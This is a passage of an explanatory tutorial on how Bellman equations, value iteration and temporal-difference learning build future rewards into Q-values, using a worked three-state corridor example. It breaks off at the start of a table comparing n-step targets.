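# How the Bellman Equations and Temporal-Difference Learning Put Future Consequences into Q-Values

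## What is a Q-value, and how can one number stand for the future?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards how to act. The program, called the *agent*, interacts step by step with everything outside it, the *environment*. At each step, the environment is in some *state* (the current situation), and the agent chooses one of the available *actions*. The agent then receives a *reward*, a single number that may be positive, negative or zero, and the environment moves to a new state. The goal is a large total reward over the whole run, and choosing the action with the highest immediate reward can easily lead to a smaller total.

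A *Q-value* is a number that estimates the total reward, immediate and later, that will follow if an agent takes a particular action in a particular state. Many agents choose by Q-values alone, taking the available action with the highest value. They compare only the values for the present state and don't work out any future states. Such an agent can still turn down an immediate reward for a larger one several steps away, because its Q-values already include estimates of later reward.

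Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of a drone that provides wireless coverage. Hovering over a dense cluster of users earns a high immediate reward, but the drone's battery is low, and if it stays it may soon lose power and fail its mission. Flying off to recharge earns less now but perhaps more in total. A controller that ranks actions by immediate reward keeps the drone where it is, but one that ranks them by accurate Q-values sends it to recharge whenever the later reward outweighs the reward lost by leaving.

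### The corridor

The same conflict appears in the *corridor*, an example small enough to work by hand. It has three states, A, B and C, and the agent starts at A.

| State | Action | Reward | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | take | 5 | the run ends |
| A | go on | 0 | the agent is at B |
| B | go on | 0 | the agent is at C |
| B | quit | 0 | the run ends |
| C | go on | 10 | the run ends |

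This table and a discount factor together define a *Markov decision process* (MDP), the standard mathematical model of a decision problem. An MDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the rewards, the discount factor, and the transition probabilities, where $p(s' \mid s, a)$ is the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to next state $s'$. In the corridor, every transition probability is 0 or 1. On a slippery floor, "go on" at A might lead to B with probability 0.8 and leave the agent at A with probability 0.2. The table would then need a row for each outcome.

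An agent's *policy* $\pi$ is a rule that gives the probability $\pi(a \mid s)$ of taking each action $a$ in each state $s$. For example, one policy is to go on in every state, and another is to go on at A and toss a coin at B.

### Adding up the rewards

The *return* is the sum of all rewards from now on, with later rewards counting for less. If $r_t$ is the reward for the action at step $t$, the return from that step is

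$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \cdots$$

where the *discount factor* $\gamma$ (gamma) is a number from 0 to 1. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by $\gamma$ once more. In the corridor $\gamma$ is 0.9, and an agent at A has three possible courses:

- Take: the return is 5.
- Go on three times: the return is $0 + 0.9 \times 0 + 0.9^2 \times 10 = 8.1$.
- Go on, then quit at B: the return is $0 + 0.9 \times 0 = 0$.

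After discounting, the reward of 10 at the far end is worth 8.1 at A, which is still more than 5. In general, going on to the end is worth $10\gamma^2$, which exceeds 5 only when gamma is above about 0.71. When gamma is 0.5, the distant reward is worth 2.5, so taking the 5 is better. When gamma is 0, only the immediate reward counts, and the agent is called myopic.

In *Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of the field, Murphy (2025) gives two reasons for discounting future rewards. The first is that the undiscounted sum of rewards can be infinite in a task that never ends, whereas the discounted sum stays finite if gamma is below 1 and rewards are bounded. For example, a reward of 1 at every step forever has a return of 10 when gamma is 0.9. The second is that discounting favours reaching rewards sooner. In Murphy's example, with gamma at 0.99, a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it takes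 15 steps to reach and 0.84 if it takes 17.

Murphy and *Bridging Control, Inference, Transport, and Thermodynamics* (2026) also interpret discounting more concretely. Discounting by gamma is equivalent to assuming that, at every step, the run has a probability of $1-\gamma$ of ending with no further reward. In the corridor, that probability is one in ten. An agent that goes on from A must survive two such chances to collect the 10, which it does with probability 0.81, so the expected reward is again 8.1. The corridor always ends within three steps, so gamma doesn't mathematically need to be below 1 here. With gamma at 1, the comparison would be 10 against 5.

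### From returns to values

A return belongs to one run, and the agent has to choose before the run has happened. What it can use is an average over the ways the run might go. The *state value* of $s$ under a policy $\pi$ is the expected return from $s$ when the agent follows $\pi$:

$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[G_t \mid s_t = s]$$

The *action value*, or Q-value, fixes the first action as well:

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[G_t \mid a_t = a,\ s_t = s]$$

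The action $a$ need not be one that the policy would have chosen. $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return from doing $a$ once and following $\pi$ from then on. The state value is the average of the action values, weighted by how often the policy takes each action:

$$V^\pi(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, Q^\pi(s,a)$$

A policy that picks "take" or "go on" with equal probability at A, and always goes on elsewhere, has Q-values at A of 5 for "take" and 8.1 for "go on". Its state value at A is the average of the two, 6.55.

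Under these definitions, one number can stand for a whole future because each reward is a number and a sequence of rewards can be added up, with gamma setting how much delay matters. Averaging accounts for chance, so if C gave a reward of 20 half the time and nothing otherwise, the Q-value of going on from A would still be 8.1. The future also depends on the agent's own later choices, which the policy in the definition specifies.

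Q-values make it easy to choose an action. The *greedy* choice in a state is the action with the highest Q-value, or $\arg\max_a Q(s,a)$. "Greedy" usually implies short-sighted, which is true of a choice based only on immediate reward, such as taking the 5 at A, but a choice based on Q-values accounts for future consequences to the extent that the Q-values do.

As Murphy points out, it is not clear how to get a policy from state values alone. With gamma at 0.9, for example, the best attainable return from B is 9, but an agent at A can't use that fact unless it also has the information that "go on" leads to B. Q-values avoid this problem because they are attached to the actions the agent has to choose between.

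### Three quantities with one name

Writers use "Q-value" for three different things, and a good deal of confusion comes from sliding between them.

The *true value of a given policy*, $Q^\pi(s,a)$, is the quantity defined above. It can be low for a good action if the policy chooses badly afterwards. For example, under a policy that always quits at B, the Q-value of going on from A is 0, so "take" is the better action at A.

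The *true value of the best policy*, written $Q^*(s,a)$, is the highest expected return that any policy can achieve after taking $a$ in $s$. For going on from A, it is 8.1, whatever policy the agent currently follows. In a finite MDP with gamma below 1, at least one policy is best in every state, and always choosing the action with the highest $Q^*$ gives such a policy.

A trained agent holds a *learned estimate* of the Q-value. Bista writes it $Q(s,a;\theta)$, where $\theta$ stands for the adjustable parameters of a neural network. In a small problem, a table can store the estimates. The MDP determines both kinds of true value (together with a policy, for $Q^\pi$), whether or not anyone has computed them. The estimate depends on what the agent has experienced and how it has learned from it, and may be badly wrong. The true values satisfy the Bellman equation, which relates each value to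 the values one step later, and learning from experience uses that relation to improve the estimates.

An error in a Q-value does not always change the agent's choice. Suppose the true Q-values are 5 for "take" and 8.1 for "go on", and the agent has the first right but estimates the second at 5.1. That estimate is 3 too low, but the agent still goes on. If the estimate were 4.9, the agent would take the 5 and receive 3.1 less in total reward. Greedy choice depends only on the order of the Q-values, so an agent can act well even when its Q-values are poor predictions.

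### Why the state has to be complete

All of this rests on an assumption about states. A state has the *Markov property* if, once the state and the action are fixed, the earlier history makes no difference to what comes next:

$$P(s_{t+1}, r_t \mid s_0, a_0, \ldots, s_t, a_t) = P(s_{t+1}, r_t \mid s_t, a_t)$$

A change to the corridor shows what goes wrong without the Markov property. Suppose that C gives a reward of 10 if the agent picked up a ticket before reaching A and 0 otherwise, but the states are still labeled only A, B and C. Going on from A is then worth 8.1 with a ticket and 0 without one. If the agent has a ticket in half of all runs, the average is 4.05, which is wrong for every run. Because 4.05 is less than 5, an agent using it would take the 5 even when it had a ticket. The average also changes with how often the agent picks up tickets, so it is not a property of A. Putting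 the ticket into the state fixes this by giving "A with a ticket" and "A without a ticket" separate values. In this sense, the Markov property is a requirement on how we describe the situation more than on the world.

Real systems often fail to meet this requirement. Bista mentions a robot whose state is its current camera image. The robot can have different velocities when the images are identical, so the same action can lead to different places. *The GUI Is Not the State* (2026) describes the same fault in software agents that operate a computer through its screen. It calls this fault *state aliasing*, in which two histories end in the same visible screen but an identical action has different consequences. The underlying world may still be Markov in such cases. *Prediction-Based Markov Violation Scores for Detecting Non-Markovian Observations in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that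 noise or a partial view can make the observations depend on the past even when the hidden state does not.

Access to the true hidden state does not in general solve the problem, as Baisero and Amato (2021) showed in *Unbiased Asymmetric Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability*. They studied agents that act on their history of observations while a second component, used only during training, assigns values to the true state of the simulator. One of their test problems is a maze with a good exit and a bad one, where the colour of a beacon identifies the good exit. If two agents stand on the same spot in the same maze but only one has seen the beacon, the state is identical, yet the agents will behave differently and can expect different returns. Baisero and Amato proved that when behaviour depends on history in this way, a single time-independent value for each state is generally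 ill-defined. They add that the practical damage varies and need not be catastrophic.

The agent instead assigns values to full histories of actions and observations. A full history leaves out nothing the agent has seen, so it always qualifies as a Markov state, but it is unwieldy because it grows at every step. Practical systems use shorter substitutes. The usual ones, according to Murphy, are the last few observations stacked together or the internal memory of a recurrent neural network, which summarises the past. The original corridor needs neither histories nor substitutes, because A, B and C contain everything that matters.

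### Storing values or predicting states

An agent can reach the right decision at A in two ways. A *model-free* agent stores values. At A it compares the stored values 5 and 8.1 and goes on, but it can't work out from them that going on leads to B. A *model-based* agent has a model of the environment, which it uses to predict the next state and reward for each action. Its designers may supply the model, as they can for a board game with known rules, or the agent may learn one from experience. At A it can use the model to search ahead. Going on leads to B, going on again leads to C, and going on from there gives a reward of 10. The discounted total is 8.1, which is more than 5.

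The two agents make the same choice here, but they can choose differently when something changes. Suppose the reward at C drops from 10 to 4. Once the model-based agent has corrected that entry in its model, its next search from A gives $0.81 \times 4 = 3.24$ for going on, so it takes the reward of 5 instead. The model-free agent still has a stored value of 8.1 for going on from A, and it will keep going on until enough new experience has lowered that value below 5. Murphy notes that methods that learn values or policies directly may need a very large number of interactions with the environment to find a good policy, which is a serious drawback when each interaction is expensive. Using a model has drawbacks too, since searching a wrong model gives wrong answers, and the search takes time at every decision.

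Many systems search a few steps ahead with a model and use stored values for the steps after that. Q-learning and its neural-network version, DQN, are model-free in their standard forms. They store Q-values and choose actions by comparing them.

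## How does the Bellman equation carry later rewards back to the present action?

Going on from A in the corridor is worth 8.1 when gamma is 0.9. Calculating that value by adding up the discounted rewards along the whole course requires knowing the entire future in advance. The *Bellman equation* gives the same value from the immediate reward and the values one step later.

### The equation for a fixed policy

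In the return from step $t$, every term after the first contains at least one factor of $\gamma$. Taking out one factor leaves the return from the next step:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma G_{t+1}$$

A Q-value is an expected return, so the next move is to average both sides over everything that might happen after action $a$ in state $s$, with the agent following policy $\pi$ from then on. The average of $r_t$ is the expected immediate reward, $r(s,a)$. The average of $G_{t+1}$ depends on where the agent lands. If it lands in $s'$, the expected return from there is the state value $V^\pi(s')$, and it lands there with probability $p(s' \mid s,a)$. Therefore

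$$Q^\pi(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, V^\pi(s')$$

This step needs the Markov property. It treats the expected return from $s'$ as the same however the agent got there, which was false in the corridor with the hidden ticket. Since a state value is the policy's average of the Q-values in that state, the equation can also be written with Q-values alone:

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a) \sum_{a'} \pi(a' \mid s')\, Q^\pi(s',a')$$

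Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues call relations of this kind consistency equations in *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026). The equation requires the values of neighbouring states to agree with each other. When a run ends, there is no next state, so the second term is 0.

Suppose a policy goes on at A and C but tosses a coin at B. Going on from B is worth $0.9 \times 10 = 9$ and quitting is worth 0, so the state value of B is their average, 4.5. The equation then gives $0 + 0.9 \times 4.5 = 4.05$ for going on from A, so "take" is the better action there under this policy.

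On the slippery floor, where "go on" at A leaves the agent at A with probability 0.2, the unknown value appears on both sides. If the agent always goes on, and $x$ is the value of going on from A,

$$x = 0.9\,(0.8 \times 9 + 0.2\,x)$$

which gives $x = 6.48/0.82 \approx 7.90$. The chance of slipping costs about 0.2. A run on this floor could in principle slip any number of times, yet one line of algebra accounts for all of those possible futures.

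### The best policy and the principle of optimality

The equation for the best policy replaces the policy's average over next actions with a maximum:

$$Q^*(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')$$

This is the *Bellman optimality equation*. It goes back to the mathematician Richard Bellman, who in the 1950s developed *dynamic programming*, a way of solving problems that involve a series of decisions. *The Theory of Dynamic Programming* (Bellman, 1954) argues that even with a moderate number of stages, it is often impractical to list every possible sequence of decisions, work out the return from each and pick the best. Twenty yes-or-no decisions allow more than a million sequences.

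Bellman argued that the obvious method requires more information than necessary. A rule that gives the right decision for the current state is enough, and with such a rule "it is never necessary to know the decisions required at subsequent times". To find the rule, Bellman used the *principle of optimality*: whatever the first state and first decisions were, the remaining decisions of an optimal policy must be optimal for the resulting state.

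If a policy's later decisions are poor, replacing them with better ones always improves the policy. For example, going on at A and then quitting at B returns 0. Going on at A and then going on twice more returns 8.1, so the original policy was not optimal. Belomestny and colleagues prove the optimality equation with the same kind of argument. The best attainable value of a state can't be lower than the value of taking the best first action there and behaving optimally afterwards, because that course of action is itself attainable.

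One of Bellman's examples has the same structure as a discounted problem, although it contains no discount factor. A miner has two gold mines and one delicate machine. Used in the first mine, the machine extracts a fraction $r$ of the gold there with probability $p$, and otherwise breaks beyond repair and extracts nothing. The second mine has its own fraction $s$ and probability $q$. If $f(x,y)$ is the most gold the miner can expect when the mines hold $x$ and $y$, then

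$$f(x,y) = \max \begin{cases} p\,[\,r x + f((1-r)x,\; y)\,] \\ q\,[\,s y + f(x,\; (1-s)y)\,] \end{cases}$$

A single term, the value of what the mines will hold after this stage, accounts for all the gold the miner might extract later. The probability that the machine survives multiplies that term, just as gamma multiplies the next value in the optimality equation.

The modern form, with a reward at each step and transition probabilities, appears in Bellman (1957), in *A Markovian Decision Process*. The application there is a machine that wears out, and the decisions are when to inspect it and when to replace parts. With $N$ stages left and the system in state $i$,

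$$f_N(i) = \max_q \Big[\, b_i(q) + \sum_j a_{ij}(q)\, f_{N-1}(j) \Big]$$

where $q$ is now the decision, $b_i(q)$ the immediate reward and $a_{ij}(q)$ the probability of moving to state $j$. There is still no discounting. Bellman proved that, if every state can lead to every other, the total grows roughly in proportion to $N$, so it has no finite limit when the process goes on forever. Blackwell, in *Discrete Dynamic Programming*, studied the discounted version, in which one unit of income $n$ days ahead is worth $\beta^n$ today. Blackwell's $\beta$ is what reinforcement learning calls gamma.

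### Unrolling the equation

Each Bellman equation mentions only a state and the states that can follow it. It may seem odd that a reward a hundred steps away could affect a value defined in this way. The way to see it is to replace the Q-value on the right-hand side with its own Bellman equation, and then do so again. For a fixed policy, starting from $s_0$ and $a_0$,

$$\begin{aligned}
Q^\pi(s_0,a_0) &= \mathbb{E}_\pi[\,r_0 + \gamma\, Q^\pi(s_1,a_1)\,] \\
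&= \mathbb{E}_\pi[\,r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 Q^\pi(s_2,a_2)\,] \\
&= \mathbb{E}_\pi[\,r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \gamma^3 Q^\pi(s_3,a_3)\,]
\end{aligned}$$

Each substitution adds one more reward, discounted by one more factor of gamma, and moves the remaining Q-value one step later. After $n$ substitutions, that Q-value is multiplied by $\gamma^n$. If rewards are bounded and gamma is below 1, this term shrinks towards zero as $n$ grows, leaving the full discounted sum of rewards. The value at the next step therefore already includes the rewards from all later steps. In the corridor, the run ends after three steps, so the remaining term is exactly zero.

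### Solving the corridor backwards

Because the corridor has an end and no loops, the optimality equation can be solved by working backward from the end and computing each Q-value once. The same method works for any task with a fixed number of steps.

- At C there is one action. Going on is worth 10.
- At B, going on is worth $0 + 0.9 \times 10 = 9$ and quitting is worth 0. The maximum is 9.
- At A, going on is worth $0 + 0.9 \times 9 = 8.1$ and taking is worth 5. The maximum is 8.1.

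The calculation for A uses nothing about C. It needs only the 9 at B, and the reward of 10 is in that 9.

Working back from C, the values of going on for a general $\gamma$ are $10$ at C, $10\gamma$ at B and $10\gamma^2$ at A. The value at A gives the same threshold as before for going on, $\gamma > \sqrt{0.5} \approx 0.707$. At B, going on is better for any $\gamma$ above 0, since the alternative gives no reward.

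Taking the maximum also removes information. Going on from A is worth 8.1 whether quitting at B gives a reward of 0, 8.9 or −1,000, because the best policy never quits when the reward for quitting is below 9. A catastrophe that the best policy is certain to avoid therefore does not change $Q^*$ at A, however close the agent comes to it.

### The future as a list of visits

For a fixed policy there is a second way to write the solution, and it separates what will happen from what it is worth. List every pair of state and action, and write the Q-values as a column $Q$ and the rewards as a column $r$ in the same order. Let $P$ be the square table whose entry in row $(s,a)$ and column $(s',a')$ is the probability that the agent, having taken $a$ in $s$, next finds itself in $s'$ and takes $a'$. The Bellman equations for all pairs then fit on one line, $Q = r + \gamma P Q$, and rearranging gives

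$$Q = (I - \gamma P)^{-1} r$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. The inverse exists whenever gamma is below 1. Each entry of $Px$ is an average of entries of $x$, so no entry of $\gamma P x$ can be larger in size than gamma times the largest entry of $x$. Subtracting $\gamma P x$ from a nonzero $x$ therefore can't give zero, and that is enough to make the matrix invertible.

The inverse is also a sum over time:

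$$(I - \gamma P)^{-1} = I + \gamma P + \gamma^2 P^2 + \gamma^3 P^3 + \cdots$$

Each row of $P^t$ gives the probabilities of being at each state-action pair $t$ steps after starting from that row's pair. The inverse combines these probabilities over all $t$ into a *discounted occupancy* for each pair, which is the expected number of visits to it, with a visit $t$ steps away counted as $\gamma^t$. The Q-value of the starting pair is the sum, over all pairs, of each pair's occupancy times its reward.

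In the corridor, for an agent that goes on from A and keeps going, the row is short:

| State and action | Discounted occupancy | Reward | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, take | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| A, go on | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B, go on | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| B, quit | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C, go on | 0.81 | 10 | 8.1 |

The products add up to 8.1. Occupancies count visits, so they can exceed 1. On the slippery floor, the agent may have to try "go on" at A more than once, so the occupancy of that pair is $1/0.82 \approx 1.22$. The occupancy of going on at C is then about 0.79, and multiplying it by 10 gives the 7.90 found earlier.

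The second column of the table describes a future in some detail. The agent will pass through B and C, and it won't quit. Belomestny and colleagues note that one can even read the policy off the occupancies in any state the agent visits, by dividing the occupancy of each action by the total for that state. Adding up the last column loses all of this. The sum does not preserve which states the agent will visit, which rewards it will receive or when it will receive them. With gamma at 0.9, all of these futures have a value of 8.1:

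- a reward of 10 after two steps;
- a reward of 8.1 at once and nothing afterwards;
- a reward of 0.81 at every step forever;
- a reward of 17.1 at once, then a loss of 10 at the next step.

The number 8.1 alone isn't enough to tell which of these cases the agent faces. An agent can also learn its occupancies, but it doesn't need them to learn Q-values. Even occupancies leave some ambiguity about timing, since an occupancy of 0.81 at C may mean a certain visit after two steps or a visit after one step with probability 0.9.

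### Why there is only one solution

We can solve the corridor by working backward from its last state, but many problems have no last state. A robot patrolling a building returns to the same rooms indefinitely, so each value depends on others that depend on it. For a fixed policy, the values satisfy linear equations, which the matrix formula solves. The maximum in the optimality equation makes the equations nonlinear, so that formula no longer applies, and it isn't obvious that they have a solution, or only one.

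The standard proof starts from an arbitrary table of guesses $Q$, with one entry per state and action. The *Bellman optimality operator* $T$ turns this table into a new one by computing the right-hand side of the optimality equation:

$$(TQ)(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a) \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

A table solves the equation exactly when $TQ = Q$, that is, when it is a *fixed point* of $T$. Now take two tables, $Q_1$ and $Q_2$, and let $d$ be the largest gap between them in any entry. In any next state, the two maxima can differ by at most $d$. To see this, take the best action according to $Q_1$. Its entry in $Q_2$ is at most $d$ lower, so the maximum of $Q_2$ is at most $d$ below the maximum of $Q_1$, and the same holds with the tables exchanged. Averaging over next states can't enlarge a gap, and the reward $r(s,a)$ is the same for both tables and cancels. For every $s$ and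 $a$, then,

$$|(TQ_1)(s,a) - (TQ_2)(s,a)| \le \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, d \le \gamma d$$

Applying $T$ to any two tables multiplies the distance between them by at most gamma, so $T$ is called a *contraction*. The operator for a fixed policy is also a contraction, by the same argument with an average in place of the maximum.

It follows that the equation has at most one solution. If two tables both solved it, applying $T$ would leave both unchanged, so the gap between them would stay at $d$. But applying $T$ must also shrink the gap to at most $\gamma d$, so $d$ must be 0 and the tables must be identical. A solution also exists. When $T$ is applied repeatedly to any starting table, each change is at most $\gamma$ times the previous one, so the tables converge to a limit, which is a fixed point of $T$. This is Banach's fixed-point theorem applied to Q-values. Since $Q^*$ satisfies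 the optimality equation, the limit must be $Q^*$.

The proof depends on gamma being below 1. Consider a state with a single action that gives a reward of 0 and leads back to the same state. With gamma at 0.9, the equation is $Q = 0.9\,Q$, and its only solution is 0, the correct value. With gamma at 1, the equation is $Q = Q$, which is true for any number.

### Value iteration

The proof is also a recipe. *Value iteration* starts with any table of Q-values and applies the operator again and again. Bellman had already proposed solving these equations by successive approximation in 1954. In the corridor, starting from zeros, the table changes as follows:

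| Round | A, take | A, go on | B, go on | B, quit | C, go on | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 9 |
| 2 | 5 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 10 | 8.1 |
| 3 | 5 | 8.1 | 9 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

Each round carries the reward at C back by one state. For the first two rounds, the greedy choice at A is to take the 5, because the value of going on does not yet include the 10. In the third round, the greedy choice becomes going on. The largest error shrinks to exactly 0.9 times its previous size in each of the first two rounds, matching the guaranteed factor, then drops to zero because the corridor ends. The starting table does not affect the final values. If every entry began at 100, the value of going on from A would be 90 after the first round, 81 after the second and 8.1 after the third.

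Good starting estimates can reduce the number of rounds, though. Bellman suggested starting with the true values of some simple policy, which ensures that the estimates never fall from one round to the next. Suppose the simple policy takes the 5 at A and quits at B. Under that policy, going on is worth 0 at A, 9 at B and 10 at C. A single round then corrects the entry at A to 8.1.

Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, give a limit on the number of rounds. To bring the largest error down from $e_0$ to $\varepsilon$, value iteration needs no more than about

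$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\log\frac{e_0}{\varepsilon}$$

rounds, where the logarithm is the natural one. The number of states doesn't appear in this formula, although each round takes longer when there are more of them. Value iteration also requires the rewards and transition probabilities, so it is a method for working out the values in a known MDP. An agent that has only its own experience can't apply the operator directly.

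### How far ahead a discount factor reaches

The quantity $1/(1-\gamma)$ in that formula is the *effective horizon*, a rough measure of how many steps ahead rewards still matter. It equals $1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \cdots$, the total discount weight on all present and future steps. The discounted occupancies in a run that never ends therefore add up to the same total. If we interpret $\gamma$ as the probability that the run continues after each step, the effective horizon is the expected length of the run.

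It is not a cut-off. With gamma at 0.9, a reward 10 steps away still keeps about 35% of its value. A longer corridor gives a better feel for the distances. Suppose the agent can take 5 now or walk through any number of empty states to reach the 10. It should walk as long as the delay leaves the 10 with more than half its value:

| Gamma | Effective horizon | Longest delay at which 10 beats 5 | Present value of 10 after 50 steps | Rounds enough to cut the error 1,000-fold |
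|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 6 steps | 0.05 | 69 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 68 steps | 6.05 | 691 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 692 steps | 9.51 | 6,908 |

Raising gamma from 0.9 to 0.99 makes the agent willing to wait about ten times as long for a reward. It also makes the Q-values harder to compute and more sensitive to mistakes in the rewards. Chen and colleagues show that the error in a Q-value can be up to the largest reward error times the effective horizon. An error of 0.1 in each reward can shift a Q-value by as much as 1 when gamma is 0.9, and 100 when gamma is 0.999.

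## How does an agent learn these values from single steps of experience?

An agent without the transition probabilities can't use value iteration, but each step gives it the state it was in, the action it took, the reward it received and the state it reached. It can use this information immediately or wait until the run ends.

### Waiting for the full return

*Monte Carlo learning* waits. When the run is over, the agent works out the return that followed each action and moves its estimate part of the way towards that return:

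$$Q(s_t,a_t) \leftarrow Q(s_t,a_t) + \alpha\,[\,G_t - Q(s_t,a_t)\,]$$

The arrow means the right-hand side replaces the old estimate. The *step size* $\alpha$ (alpha), a number from 0 to 1, sets how far the estimate moves. With a step size of 0.5, an old estimate of 0 and a return of 8.1, the new estimate is 4.05. Averaging observed returns is the most direct way to estimate a Q-value, and it doesn't use the Bellman equation.

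*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out two limitations. The agent learns nothing until the run ends, which rules out tasks that never end. Returns also have high *variance* (they differ widely from run to run) because each one adds up all the random rewards along the way.

### Learning from the next estimate

*Temporal-difference learning* (TD learning) updates an estimate one step later, using the estimate for the next state. *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences* (Sutton, 1988) explains the idea with a weather forecaster who predicts every day whether it will rain on Saturday. Suppose the forecaster gives a 50% chance of rain on Monday and 75% on Tuesday. The conventional method compares both forecasts with Saturday's weather. A TD method raises the prediction for days like Monday as soon as Tuesday's forecast is available, because that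 forecast is for the same event and uses more information.

The simplest version for state values is *TD(0)*:

$$V(s_t) \leftarrow V(s_t) + \alpha\,\delta_t, \qquad \delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

The quantity $\delta_t$ is the *TD error*. Its first two terms, $r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1})$, form the *target*, which is the right-hand side of the Bellman equation with one observed reward and one observed next state in place of the averages. A positive TD error means the step turned out better than the old estimate implied. Because the target contains an estimate, TD learning is a form of *bootstrapping*. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes it as a combination of two older methods, since it samples from experience like Monte Carlo learning and bootstraps like dynamic programming.

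Bootstrapping makes successive estimates agree with each other, but they can agree and still be wrong. According to Sutton, the earliest known TD method was in Arthur Samuel's 1959 checkers program, which adjusted its score for each board position towards its score for the next. The program never corrected the score of a final position to match the result of the game. A useless function that gave every position the same score would therefore have satisfied its learning rule, and Samuel found that the program could get worse during long sessions of self-play. TD(0) avoids this problem because its targets include the rewards the agent actually receives.

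### The Q-learning update

Christopher Watkins extended the idea from predicting values to choosing actions. Watkins (1989), in *Learning from Delayed Rewards*, a doctoral thesis, asked how animals might learn the optimal behaviour that dynamic programming can calculate, given that they are unlikely to carry out such calculations. In a later recollection, *Turing Award 2025*, Watkins describes reading a 1962 textbook by Bellman and Dreyfus that took the whole MDP as known. Watkins wondered what an agent could learn if it lived inside the MDP and saw only one state at a time. The simplest method to come out of this was *Q-learning*:

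$$Q(s_t,a_t) \leftarrow Q(s_t,a_t) + \alpha\,\Big[\,r_t + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s_{t+1},a') - Q(s_t,a_t)\,\Big]$$

Each part has a simple role:

- $Q(s_t,a_t)$ is the current estimate for the action just taken, and it is the only entry in the table that changes.
- $r_t$ is the reward just received.
- $\max_{a'} Q(s_{t+1},a')$ is the highest stored estimate in the state just reached. The agent looks it up and need not take that action next. (A variant, SARSA, uses the estimate for the action that the agent does take next.)
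- $\gamma$ discounts that estimate by one step.
- The whole bracket is the TD error for Q-values, and $\alpha$ sets how much of it to add.

The update works without the transition probabilities $p(s' \mid s,a)$ from the Bellman equation, because the environment produces next states with exactly those probabilities. On the slippery floor, "go on" at A succeeds four times in five and is worth about 7.90. When the agent reaches B, the target is $0.9 \times 9 = 8.1$, so the TD error is about +0.20. When it slips, the target is $0.9 \times 7.90 \approx 7.11$, so the TD error is about −0.79. On average, four small increases cancel one larger decrease, so the estimate stays near 7.90 even though the agent never estimates how often it slips.

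This example also shows that a nonzero TD error doesn't mean the estimate is wrong. In a random environment, even the true values produce errors at individual steps, though these errors average to zero.

### Six passes through the corridor

Suppose every estimate in the original corridor starts at 0, the step size is 0.5, and the agent repeatedly walks from A through B to C. It updates each estimate as it leaves the corresponding state.

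| Pass | A, go on | B, go on | C, go on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | 0 | 2.25 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 1.01 | 4.5 | 8.75 |
| 4 | 2.53 | 6.19 | 9.38 |
| 5 | 4.05 | 7.31 | 9.69 |
| 6 | 5.32 | 8.02 | 9.84 |
| True value | 8.1 | 9 | 10 |

On the first pass, the agent leaves A and B before it has received any reward, so both targets are 0. At C the target is 10, and C's estimate moves halfway there, to 5. On the second pass, the target at B is $0.9 \times 5 = 4.5$, which raises B's estimate to 2.25. The agent had already updated A by then, so A's estimate first changes on the third pass, when its target is $0.9 \times 2.25 = 2.025$.

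A reward's effect on the estimates therefore moves back by one transition per visit. Until it reaches a state, the agent chooses there as if the reward did not exist. If the agent already has the correct value of 5 for "take", its greedy choice at A remains "take" for the first five passes, although it has collected the 10 each time. The estimate for going on becomes higher only after the sixth pass.

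A longer distance and a smaller step size both lengthen the delay. With a step size of 0.1, the estimated value of going on at A doesn't exceed 5 until the 32nd pass. In a corridor of 50 states, the estimate at the start doesn't change until the 50th pass, and with a step size of 0.5 it takes about 100 passes to reach half its true value.

The table also assumes that the agent keeps going on, which a purely greedy agent wouldn't do. After it took the 5 once, its estimate would be 2.5 for "take" and still 0 for going on, so it would never go on to discover the 10. Q-learning needs some *exploration*, which means trying actions that the agent's current estimates don't favour. A common method, *epsilon-greedy*, picks a random action with a small probability $\varepsilon$ and the greedy one otherwise. In *Turing Award 2025*, Watkins shows this method on a grid of 500 by 500 cells with one rewarding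 target and $\varepsilon$ at 0.1. Partway through learning, high values have spread slowly outward from the target in uneven fingers, and the agent still has no effective policy in the regions they haven't reached. Watkins concludes that reinforcement learning provides only half an algorithm, and that the other half is controlling exploration.

### Moving rewards back faster

One remedy is to store the run and update the estimates in reverse order. If the agent updates C first, then B, then A, the estimates after one pass are 5 for C, 2.25 for B and 1.01 for A, and the estimate for going on at A exceeds 5 on the fourth pass. Sutton recommended this for learning from an existing set of data, but it means the agent can't learn during the run.

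An *n-step return* uses several observed rewards before it turns to an estimate:

$$G_t^{(n)} = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \cdots + \gamma^{n-1} r_{t+n-1} + \gamma^n V(s_{t+n})$$

With $n = 1$ this is the TD(0) target. When $n$ is large enough to reach the end of the run, the last term disappears and the target is the full return of Monte Carlo learning. In the corridor, the choice of $n$ has a large effect on the estimate for going on at A:

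| Target | Pass 1 | Pass 2 | Pass 3 | Pass 4 | Pass 5 | Pass 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 0 | 0 | 1.01 | 2.53 | 4.05 | 5.32 |
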